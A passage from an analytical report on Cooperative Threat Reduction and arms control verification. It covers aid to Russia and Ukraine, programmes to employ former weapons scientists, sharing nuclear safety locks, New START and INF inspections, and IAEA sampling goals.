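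The heptyl plant at Krasnoyarsk was ready for testing in January 2002. The next month Russian officials told the Pentagon that they had used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. By July the Pentagon had spent $95.5 million on designing and building conversion plants that it no longer needed, and guarding and maintaining the heptyl plant was costing over $197,000 a month.

An audit, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002), found several causes:

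- The implementing agreement did not oblige Russia to hand over the fuel.
- It gave the Pentagon too little access to check and no remedy if Russia failed to deliver.
- American officials had not inspected the containers and rail cars since June 1999.
- Nobody had listed other uses of the fuel as a risk.

The last of these is hard to excuse, because in September 1993 the United States had itself signed an agreement letting Russia into the commercial launch market, which created a market for the fuel. The loss was financial, since the fuel had still been removed from the missiles and Russia had found a cheaper way to dispose of it than the method the United States was funding.

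A second failure followed at Votkinsk, where local opposition kept a plant for burning solid rocket motors from being built. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2005 that the two projects together had cost almost $200 million. That is about 4 per cent of what Congress had given the Pentagon's programme by 2002.

In 2003 Congress wrote both lessons into law. The Pentagon could commit no more than 40 per cent of the cost of a new construction project until it had the permits needed to begin building, unless it declared an exception in the national interest. Every construction or dismantlement project expected to cost the Pentagon more than $50 million needed an American manager on site. The manager had to check that the material to be destroyed was available, and to suspend American work if the other side missed a critical step. The Pentagon also had to certify each year whether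 the recipient would use each new building as intended. GAO found that management had improved since 2003.

Disputes over access lasted longer than disputes over money. For several years Russia would not say how many warhead storage sites needed better security or let Americans in to design the upgrades. The transparency–security trade-off applied even though Russia was asking for help. In 2003 the two governments agreed on limited access. After Bush and Putin promised in February 2005 to speed up the work, Russia identified the sites, and the upgrades were complete by the end of 2008. The Americans never worked at sites where weapons were in operational use.

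### Did the aid pay for new weapons?

Critics in Congress argued that every dollar America spent on scrapping old missiles freed a dollar that Russia could spend on new ones. Giving equipment instead of cash does not remove the problem, because a donated crane also frees money if the recipient would have bought one anyway.

How much money aid frees for the recipient depends on what the recipient would have done without it. Suppose the donor spends *A*, the recipient would otherwise have paid for a share *s* of the same work, and the recipient puts a share *m* of the savings into new weapons. The aid then indirectly funds new weapons worth *A* × *s* × *m*. If *A* is $400 million, *s* is 20 per cent and *m* is 25 per cent, that is $20 million.

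In the 1990s *s* was probably low for guarding warheads and moving them safely, because the Russian state often could not pay its own officers. It was higher for dismantling missiles that START required Russia to remove. By 2012 Russia could afford most of the work, which made the objection much stronger, but by then the aid was tiny compared with Russia's defence budget of tens of billions of dollars.

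The objection also limits what supporters can claim. If Russia would have destroyed a missile anyway, the aid freed Russian money, and supporters can claim little credit for the missile's destruction. They can claim that credit if Russia would otherwise have kept the missile, but in that case the aid freed little beyond the cost of maintaining it. Claiming full credit for everything on the scorecard therefore assumes that Russia would have done none of the work itself, which is implausible for START eliminations.

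Russia built new strategic missiles throughout these years, as START allowed. The American law's condition on modernisation did not prevent this, because "legitimate defense requirements" could mean almost anything. An American defence planner might still prefer a smaller Russian arsenal with some new missiles and well-guarded warheads to a larger, older one whose warheads were badly guarded.

### Ukraine's bargain

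Besides help with scrapping weapons, Ukraine's leaders wanted compensation for the uranium in the warheads and some protection against Russia. In January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a statement under which Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, according to Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*, Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium, the United States would continue CTR aid, and the United States, Russia and Britain would give security assurances once Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

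The three governments gave the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum, signed on 5 December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use force against it except in self-defence, and not to coerce it economically. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. American negotiators had insisted on "assurances" instead of "guarantees", because a guarantee might have implied a duty to fight.

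Ukraine carried out its part, and the last strategic warheads left the country by June 1996. Atomic Archive puts their number at about 1,900, somewhat above other counts. In return, Russia supplied reactor fuel, and Congress had provided $593 million by 2014 to eliminate missiles, silos and bombers in Ukraine. Russia broke the memorandum by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but had never promised to send troops, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

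Some people conclude that Ukraine should have kept the bombs, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued as early as 1993 that it would need them to deter Russia. A working Ukrainian deterrent might have prevented the later invasions, but the attempt to build one could equally have provoked an earlier war. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have had to build its own command system and replace ageing warheads while its economy was collapsing and both Russia and the United States were putting pressure on it.

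Ukraine permanently gave up its weapons in exchange for fuel, help with dismantling and security assurances. The fuel and help arrived, but the assurances were promises about the indefinite future, with no penalty for breaking them, made partly by the state that Ukraine feared. A government considering a similar exchange after 2014 is likely to give such promises very little weight. It will ask for more in advance, for a treaty with an ally that is willing to fight, or for a slower schedule on which it surrenders weapons only as the other side delivers. The buyer must therefore offer more, and may be unable to offer enough to a state whose main worry is invasion.

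### How Russia left

Russia began leaving CTR before the Ukraine crisis. In mid-2012 Washington proposed extending the umbrella agreement with most of its 1992 terms unchanged. Russian officials answered in October that they were prepared to let it lapse. They reportedly objected that the United States could visit Russian nuclear facilities while Russia had no similar right in America. Some American analysts thought the objection reasonable, since Russia could now pay for the work and wanted to be treated as a partner. But Pentagon contracting rules required access to equipment bought with American money, so the negotiators had limited room to compromise. Sam Nunn said he hoped and expected any changes to strengthen the partnership.

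The agreement expired in June 2013. The two governments had just signed a narrower replacement under a multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia that already included liability and tax rules. The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* quotes President Barack Obama praising it as a "constructive, cooperative relationship". The replacement allowed continued work on civilian nuclear material, research reactors and old submarines, but Russia's defence ministry took no part. Joint work on missiles, warhead storage and chemical weapons stopped.

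After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the other G-8 members suspended it from the group, and the U.S. House of Representatives voted to block threat reduction money for Russia until its forces left Ukraine. That December, Russian officials told their American counterparts that most of the remaining joint work on security at Russian nuclear sites would end in 2015.

After the break, Russia still had the fences, alarms, storage vaults and training centres, and had taken over responsibility for running them. Its chemical weapons destruction plants kept working until the stockpile was gone. Russia also continued to take back Soviet-supplied uranium from reactors in other countries, including Poland in 2016, because this didn't require opening a Russian military base. But American officials can no longer visit the sites to check whether Russia has replaced worn-out sensors or still trains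 the guards.

### Syria, and the programme in 2026

The United States and Russia cooperated on one more disarmament operation while their relations deteriorated. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Washington and Moscow then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September.

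CTR normally needs a willing host and safe working conditions. Syria was in a civil war, and no country offered to destroy the most dangerous chemicals on its own soil, so the Pentagon did the work at sea. It fitted out a cargo ship, the MV *Cape Ray*, with equipment that breaks down chemical agents in hot water and other liquids. Syrian forces moved the chemicals to the port of Latakia, Danish and Norwegian ships carried them out, and in the summer of 2014 the crew of the *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes in the Mediterranean. By April 2014, CTR had allocated $160 million to the effort, mostly for preparing the ship and equipping inspectors.

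The operation removed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. Aid could not eliminate weapons that Syria had not declared, and the Syrian air force used sarin again in 2017. The operation was possible at short notice because the Pentagon already had a budget, legal authority and experienced staff, and because Congress had allowed CTR to work outside the former Soviet Union since 2003.

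All of the programme's work now falls under that wider remit. According to the *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* from the Department of War (the Defense Department until 2025), CTR helps partner countries to secure or eliminate nuclear, chemical and biological materials and to stop smuggling. Biological laboratories became its largest area of work in the 2010s. Congress provided $282.8 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has asked for $221.3 million for 2027, a 22 per cent cut. The administration says it wants allies and partners to share more of the burden.

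## Employing weapons scientists and sharing safety technology

The people who had designed Soviet missiles still knew how to build them after the missiles were dismantled, and in the 1990s many of these people were poor. A study for the Carnegie Endowment of eight Russian cities that specialised in nuclear weapons or missiles found that more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month (The Japan Times, 2001). Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself in 1996, when his staff had gone more than five months without pay, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

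Some weapons experts tried to sell their services abroad. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a memoir by Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, who reported that he had offered to sell his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. Experts could also pass on their knowledge without leaving the country, and Parrish and Robinson (2000) pointed to foreigners who came to institutes in the former Soviet Union to learn about weapons. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security.

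A programme to employ weapons scientists may fail even if it satisfies 95 per cent of a country's weapons designers, whereas one that guards 95 per cent of the country's plutonium has done most of its job. An assessment by the National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union the secrets of the first atomic bombs, could do the damage that employing scientists is meant to prevent. Paying scientists can make them less likely to sell their knowledge but cannot stop a determined spy.

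### How the science centre worked

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began work in 1994 and gave competitive grants for civilian research. A project went through these steps:

1. A team at a research institute wrote a proposal. The team had to include at least some weapons researchers, and its own government had to consent.
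2. The governments that would pay reviewed the proposal for scientific merit and possible military use, and decided whether to fund it.
3. Each participant declared what weapons experience he or she had. The institute's director certified the declaration, and then so did the ministry in charge.
4. The centre paid participants for their work through their personal bank accounts, free of tax.
5. Auditors checked a selection of projects.

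Paying individuals directly prevented tax collectors from taking the money and directors from spending it on other bills. By December 2007, the centre had spent $785.2 million on 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants (Gerber and Ball, 2008, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*). Projects averaged about $305,000 and 27 participants each.

The checks were weaker than the procedure suggests. In 1996 US defence auditors examined 17 of the centre's projects and found poor records of working time in about half. The Russian government refused to supply participants' résumés, so the donors relied largely on declarations that Russian officials had certified. The centre also could not easily find out what people did after a grant ended. Whether anyone could track them over the long term was still an open question in a 2005 White House review of American support for the programme.

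President Dmitri Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the centre. By then it had spent more than $850 million, as WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports. Russia left in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

### Did grants change what scientists would do?

Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to measure the effect of this support. The State Department, which ran the American side of the programme, paid for their survey. They published the results in the journal *International Security* as *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005).

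Interviewers from a Russian polling firm questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. They took names at random from the centre's lists of successful and unsuccessful applicants, and used staff records to find people who had never applied. They asked the scientists about pay, grants, morale, reforms to Russian science and plans to emigrate, and whether they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

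About a fifth said they would. In a talk on the results, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber put the share at 12 per cent among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among those who had not. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The grants may not have caused the gap. Scientists who win Western grants probably speak better English, know more people abroad and have better prospects in Europe or America, all of which would make working in North Korea less attractive even without a grant. The interviewers also told people that the study was meant to evaluate Western programmes, so anyone hoping for another grant had a reason to give a reassuring answer.

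*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the abstract of a conference paper on Ball and Gerber's survey, reports that Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to work in such countries. Russian foundations also award grants by competition, so if the Western result merely showed that good scientists win grants, Russian grants should have had a similar association. The difference makes it more likely that Western grants had a real effect, though English skills and foreign contacts could still explain the result.

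Rejected applicants would be a better comparison group, because they also wanted Western money. But they made up only 12 per cent of the sample, or about 72 people, and the published summary combines them with scientists who never applied. A future programme that cannot fund every good proposal could choose by lottery among those of similar quality, then follow the funded and unfunded applicants for several years.

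The sample also left out the people whom governments feared most. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the interviewers went to "open" ones, which did civilian research and some military work. Within that group, scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go. In 2004 the researchers reached 600 people in eleven closed biological institutes, but only by letting the institutes' own employees conduct the interviews. Gerber and Ball left those answers out of their 2008 analysis because they could not vouch for the data's validity. The survey is decent evidence that scientists with Western grants gave more reassuring answers, but much weaker evidence about what a bomb designer would have done.

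### Who received the money

The US Energy Department began its own programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994. It supplemented scientists' salaries in the short term and tried to create lasting private-sector jobs by pairing institutes with American companies. By April 2007 the department reported supporting over 16,770 people and creating 2,790 jobs.

Auditors could confirm neither achievement. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) analysed 97 projects with complete payment records, covering 6,453 people. Of these, 54 per cent claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's guidance required at least 60 per cent of each project's participants to have such experience from Soviet times, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. About 15 per cent of the participants were born in 1970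 or later, too late to have done much for the Soviet programmes.

Companies and institutes supplied the job figures, and the department did not check them. It had reported 350 jobs at one institute, but staff there told the auditors that only 160 people had worked, most of them part time. Nobody could say how many of the 2,790 jobs had lasted.

The 54 per cent may not hold for the whole programme, because GAO chose its projects by judgement and could use only those with complete records. Some participants may also have hidden their past, and three officials at American laboratories told the auditors that Russian law forbade asking about it. But secrecy cannot explain the birth dates. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed also said that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

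John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists (Bellona, 2008). Officials at Livermore argued that older experts teach younger ones, so a programme that excluded younger scientists would miss some of those with weapons knowledge. That is true, but the same argument would justify paying every new generation indefinitely. According to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), the Energy Department's nuclear security agency accepted that it should document scientists' backgrounds and count jobs better, but disputed the need to reconsider the programme.

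The survey and the audit are compatible, because grants can make scientists less willing to work for a dangerous state even if many recipients aren't weapons experts. On the generous assumption that grants caused the whole 13-point gap and affected weapons experts equally, paying 100 experts would make 13 of them unwilling to work for such a state. If only 46 of the 100 recipients were experts, as in GAO's sample, about six experts would change their minds. At the average payment of roughly $3,900 a person, that is $65,000 for each of the six, before overheads. The grants would still be good value if they kept even one capable designer at home, but the money would be wasted if none of the six knew anything useful.

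The State Department had a better way of deciding when to end support. It "graduated" an institute from the science centres once the institute could, for example, pay salaries regularly and attract other funding. GAO found the Energy Department still supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that had already graduated. By then, a senior official of Russia's atomic agency was telling the auditors that the programme was no longer relevant because the Russian economy was strong. A designer should write such exit tests into the first agreement, while the need is still obvious and before any institute or laboratory depends on the money.

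### Laboratory to laboratory

Russian institutes also needed help guarding nuclear material. The Soviet system had relied on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the secret police, which did little to stop an employee from taking small amounts out. Many sites had no accurate inventory, so they might not have noticed a theft.

American and Russian weapons scientists met before their governments had agreed on what to do. In February 1992 the directors of the two main Russian weapons laboratories, including Nechai, visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and their American counterparts visited Russia the same month. By September 1993 Los Alamos scientists were conducting joint experiments on strong magnetic fields in Sarov, where Soviet physicists had designed their first bomb.

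The official programme for guarding material moved more slowly. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in 1993, but at first Russia would open only a plant for low-enriched reactor fuel, which held no bomb material. In 1994 the Energy Department allowed its laboratories to contract directly with Russian institutes. Within a year, new sensors and barriers protected a building holding weapons-usable uranium at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute.

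Direct contracts were faster, partly because a laboratory could order a single piece of work, such as a radiation detector for one doorway, without first settling terms for an entire country. The Pentagon was supposed to buy American goods where it could, but the laboratories could pay Russian engineers to build and install Russian equipment. The institutes therefore earned money from the work and could repair the equipment themselves. An American who had spent a career at Los Alamos also knew which questions a Russian colleague was not allowed to answer, and could demonstrate a method on unclassified material instead.

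The informal approach became harder to defend as annual spending grew from a few million dollars to more than $100 million. Legislators wanted proof that equipment was in place, which required access to sensitive buildings, and officials in Washington and Moscow took over decisions from technical staff. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and Congress restricted visits to the weapons laboratories from several countries, including Russia. Russia's security service meanwhile tightened its control over visits and contacts with foreigners. The Energy Department suspended much of the remaining scientific exchange after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and in October 2016 Russia suspended a research agreement that the two governments had signed three years earlier.

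Cooperation with China followed a similar course. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos during the first visits to Russia, traces this cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s. He writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn. American and Chinese laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material in the 1990s, until the espionage accusations of 1999 ended the exchange.

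Unofficial groups later restored some contact. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against terrorists. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint training centre near Beijing. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped, but American and Chinese experts met at the centre in July 2026 for talks that NTI, an American non-profit, helped to host (NTI, 2026). Such meetings keep experts in touch, but without government support the experts can do little to improve security at actual sites.

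### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by a higher authority. Everyone is safer when a rival's weapons have these locks, because they make the weapons hard for a rogue officer or a thief to use. But sharing the knowledge needed to fit the locks may also reveal how warheads work.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that whether states share safety technology with rivals depends on how complex the technology is and how well the two countries' technical experts know each other. Sharing a simple idea takes little contact, but a complex system requires practical skill that drawings do not convey, so specialists have to work side by side. Each side may then learn more about the other's weapons than it should, and governments are unlikely to allow such work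 unless the specialists have already built up some trust.

A lock is basically a coded switch in the circuit that arms the weapon. President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the approach in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, hoping that the Soviet Union would do something similar. This was safe because knowing that a lock exists does not help anyone bypass it. The Soviet Union later installed its own devices, but it already kept very tight political control of its warheads, so the speech may have made little difference.

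Later locks were much more complex. Engineers built them deep inside the warhead, so that a thief could not bypass them without taking it apart, and some disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. A country that helps another with such a lock has to know about the other's firing system and may reveal details of its own. Advice on other safety features is even more sensitive. To help another country prevent a nuclear explosion when a fire or a fall sets off a warhead's conventional explosive, an adviser has to discuss how the explosive compresses the core, which is close to advising on bomb design.

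In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with warhead locks, and the Clinton administration refused. It cooperated more with Russia, and in December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security. By then American designers had been working with Russian designers for almost three years, while their contacts with Chinese designers were newer and narrower. The difference fits Ding's argument, though relations between governments explain it about as well. Washington regarded Yeltsin's Russia as a partner and feared that Russian warheads would go missing. China had a much smaller arsenal and had not collapsed as the Soviet Union had.

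After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the George W. Bush administration considered sharing nuclear-weapon locks with Pakistan. It instead provided training for guards and equipment that didn't involve the warheads themselves, such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Ding's theory can explain that choice, but so can the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. American lawyers thought that advice on locks might count as such help. Pakistani officers also objected, because a foreign lock might contain a hidden means of disabling the weapon. Ding's theory is more useful for deciding how to share safety technology than for predicting whether a government will share it, because there are so few cases and because politics, law and technology often favour the same decision.

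### Does this help make the rival stronger?

The main objection to all these programmes is that they may strengthen a dangerous state. Raising experts' pay can keep a weapons institute open, and a government that trusts the locks on its weapons may put more of them on alert or spread them among more bases. Safety advice might also lead a rival to keep weapons it would otherwise have retired as too hazardous.

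The benefit of sharing locks depends on how many more weapons the rival then keeps ready. If a lock cuts each ready weapon's yearly chance of unauthorised use by 90 per cent, the rival would have to keep ten times as many ready before the total risk of unauthorised use returned to its old level. If a poor lock cuts the chance by only 30 per cent, about 1.4 times as many would be enough. This simple calculation leaves out deliberate attack, which more ready weapons could make quicker or more destructive. It suggests that sharing a good lock is usually worthwhile when the rival already has an arsenal and will keep it anyway. The argument is much weaker for a state that is still deciding whether to build an arsenal, because the help might persuade it to go ahead.

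The objection to funding scientists, like the one to funding dismantlement, grew stronger as Russia recovered, and by 2007 American money that helped weapons institutes recruit was hard to justify as threat reduction. But cutting off an institute completely would not necessarily have closed it, and the donors would have lost one of their few chances to see who worked there and on what.

Guarding nuclear material is the easiest of these programmes to justify, because a detector in a doorway can stop a theft but adds almost nothing to the explosive power, range or accuracy of the owner's weapons. Providing one may also reveal less than helping with a warhead, since specialists can develop the method on ordinary samples and let the owner install it alone. But the donor then has to rely on the owner's word that the detector is switched on.

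## Deciding what to declare, count and inspect

A state that pays to guard a rival's plutonium can live with not knowing whether every detector is switched on, because a system that partly works is still better than none. A state that is cutting its own arsenal has more to lose from a wrong guess about the other side. The two governments have to

1. choose an object they can count that stands for the danger
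2. define it
3. declare how many they have and where
4. check the declarations
5. look for objects that nobody declared
6. decide how much doubt they can tolerate.

They should discuss tolerable doubt from the start, because it determines how many inspections they need.

### Choosing and defining the object

The danger in a nuclear arsenal lies in its warheads, but a warhead is small enough to move in a van. Silos, submarines and bombers are much easier to find, and without a missile or a bomber a warhead cannot quickly reach another continent. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range forces until February 2026, therefore combined three limits for each side:

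- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not
- 1,550 deployed warheads.

Satellites could count most of the launchers, as they had under SALT I, but only inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Some weapons cannot be counted at all. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that attempts to limit nuclear systems with ranges under 500 kilometres failed, partly because nobody could verify whether an aircraft was carrying nuclear or ordinary bombs. With cyber weapons, he thinks the most states can do is agree on targets they will not attack and on norms of responsible use.

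Each limit needs a counting rule. The negotiators of the 1991 START Treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, usually the most that its owner had tested it with, and multiplied that by the number of missiles. Nobody had to count all the warheads, but a missile carrying fewer than the assigned number generally still counted in full. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), New START counted the warheads actually on each missile but only one for each bomber, although some bombers could carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Fifty such bombers would have counted as 50 warheads but could have carried 1,000. The negotiators accepted this gap because neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count.

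Definitions also have to cover weapons that do not exist yet. New START defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. Critics pointed out that a railway wagon is not self-propelled and that the Soviet Union had once put missiles on trains. Defenders replied that the treaty's general definition of a launcher would cover a rail launcher anyway, and that a joint commission could settle the question if Russia built one. Treaty drafters should provide for such a commission because they cannot foresee every new weapon.

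The two sides must also agree on when an object stops counting. To remove a bomber from the count under START, they had to cut it up, and to remove a silo they had to blow it up or dig it out. New START allowed cheaper methods of disabling a launcher. The owner might have to demonstrate the method, but the other side could not reject it. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that converted American submarine tubes and B-52 bombers had permanently lost their nuclear role. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without resolving the complaint.

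### What New START inspectors could see

Each side gave the other a database of its forces, updated every six months. Every missile in it had a unique identifier, usually the factory serial number. When one side moved a missile between declared sites, it notified the other, and by April 2020 the two had exchanged 19,852 notifications. An undeployed missile could be only at listed sites, or in transit for up to 30 days. These rules made a hidden stockpile riskier to keep, because a satellite image of one missile in the wrong place would be evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew how many others there were.

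The treaty allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Eight could take place at storage depots, repair shops, test ranges and other sites without deployed weapons. The other ten were for missile, submarine and bomber bases, where a check on a missile's warheads went as follows:

1. The hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base was carrying.
2. The inspectors picked one missile.
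3. The hosts showed them its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. They could put covers over the cones, but the covers had to leave the number visible.
4. The inspectors counted the cones and compared the result with the number they had been given.

The treaty counted each cone as one warhead, even if it held a conventional warhead, so inspectors did not need to know what was inside. They also had no right to count stored warheads, which the treaty did not limit.

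Critics objected that New START allowed only 18 inspections a year, when START had allowed 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favoured the new treaty, answered that inspectors could now do in one visit to a base what had previously taken two, so 18 inspections were equivalent to the old 28. American inspectors also had only 35 sites to cover, all in Russia, compared with 70 across four former Soviet states under START. If the 18 inspections are counted as 28, the average per site doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. Both countries used all 18 of their inspections in each of the first nine years, then suspended inspections in 2020 because of the coronavirus.

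### Destroying missiles and watching a factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 set the limit at zero, which simplified counting because any missile of a banned type found after the deadline was a violation. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), inspectors first visited the declared sites to confirm the starting numbers. They then watched the missiles being destroyed, checked that closed sites had stopped work, and could make short-notice visits for ten years after the elimination deadline. The owner had to give 30 days' notice of each round of destruction and could not begin until inspectors were present. Soviet crews blew up missiles at some sites and launched 72 others to destroy them, while the Americans burned the rocket motors on the ground. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

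Making sure that nobody built more was harder. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant and watched its gates day and night, for up to 13 years, without ever going in. They could weigh and measure any railway car large enough to hold a banned missile, and use an imaging machine to measure the missile inside its canister. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25, so its length could show which missile it was. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened and look inside.

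Soviet inspectors received similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The United States had no comparable missile for them to worry about, and designated Magna mainly to make the two sides' obligations match.

The right to open a canister gave American inspectors at Votkinsk another way to check missiles in March 1990, when a dispute kept them from using their X-ray imaging machine. Soviet officials had objections to the machine, including how the Americans stored its tapes, and began to move missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors use it. The Americans had one canister opened, measured the other rail cars by hand and protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

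New START did not include permanent monitoring at factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that this was because such monitoring was expensive and the two governments trusted each other more by 2010. Inspectors watching a factory's gate also learn nothing about a second factory they do not know exists.

### How many items to check

Inspectors can rarely look at everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose a state has declared *N* items, *d* of which violate the agreement, and inspectors check *n* of them. The chance that their sample misses any particular violation is 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance of missing all *d* is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. If the inspecting side is willing to accept a chance β of missing them all, it needs

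n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For 200 items, 5 violations and a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1 and its fifth root is 0.631, so the inspectors need 200 × (1 − 0.631), or about 74 checks. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the formula is an approximation, but in this case the exact calculation also gives 74.

The number of inspections needed depends heavily on how many violations there are. To have a 90% chance of finding a single violation among 200 items, inspectors would have to check 180 of them, but if there were 20 violations, they would need to check only 22. A designer should therefore decide how large a violation would be dangerous before deciding how many inspections to ask for.

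New START's ten base inspections a year were enough to catch large-scale cheating but not small-scale cheating. Suppose a country had put two extra warheads on each of 50 missiles out of 500. Ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles within a year, and about 96 per cent within three years. If it had cheated on only five missiles, the chance would be about 10 per cent a year. But five missiles would have given it just ten extra warheads, compared with a limit of 1,550. (In practice, the inspectors chose a base before they chose a missile, which makes the true figures depend on where the cheating took place.)

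The formula assumes that a check always recognises a violation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to find nuclear warheads in orbit, drops that assumption. If inspectors examine a fraction *f* of the satellites and recognise a warhead on an examined satellite with probability κ, the chance of finding none of *D* warheads is approximately (1 − κ*f*)ᴰ. In the example of 200 items, if inspectors recognised four out of five violations they checked, the chance of detection would fall from 90 to about 83 per cent. The study adds that a state can combine methods, for instance by inspecting some payloads on the ground and fewer satellites in space.

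Sampling works only if the host doesn't know in advance which items inspectors will choose and can't swap them afterward. It also covers only declared items. If a state accurately declares 200 items but hides 50 more in a warehouse, inspectors can check all 200 and find nothing wrong.

### Turning bomb material into inspection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civil nuclear material to make them. Its agreements call for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but give no figures for either. An advisory group of technical experts proposed figures in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a Los Alamos training course, gives the quantities and detection probabilities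 that inspectors use. Inspectors also have a time goal for each kind of material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into bomb components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection probability | Time goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 90% | 1 month, or 3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 90% | 1 month, or 3 months in spent fuel |
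| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 50% | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 50% | 1 year |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for processing losses. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Critics have long argued that a modern designer would need less, which would make the threshold too high.

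In Geist's example, a power station has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A state would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to obtain 75 kg. The sampling formula gives 4.5, so inspectors count all 100 assemblies and measure five chosen at random. A 90 per cent chance of detection would require 15 measurements.

Plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid are harder to inspect, because a state could take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. Inspectors use three kinds of measurement. A quick one shows whether a container holds any nuclear material, a slower one shows whether the amount is within about 10 per cent of the declared figure, and a laboratory analysis shows whether it is within 1 per cent. In Geist's example of 200 containers averaging 5 kg each, inspectors must make six quick measurements, three slower ones and one laboratory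 analysis.

Measurement error becomes a serious problem in the largest plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the annual total only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the agency raised an alarm at every 8 kg discrepancy, it would regularly accuse honest operators. It therefore also relies on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring, which can show that nobody removed anything even when the measurements are too imprecise to do so.

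### Looking for what nobody declared

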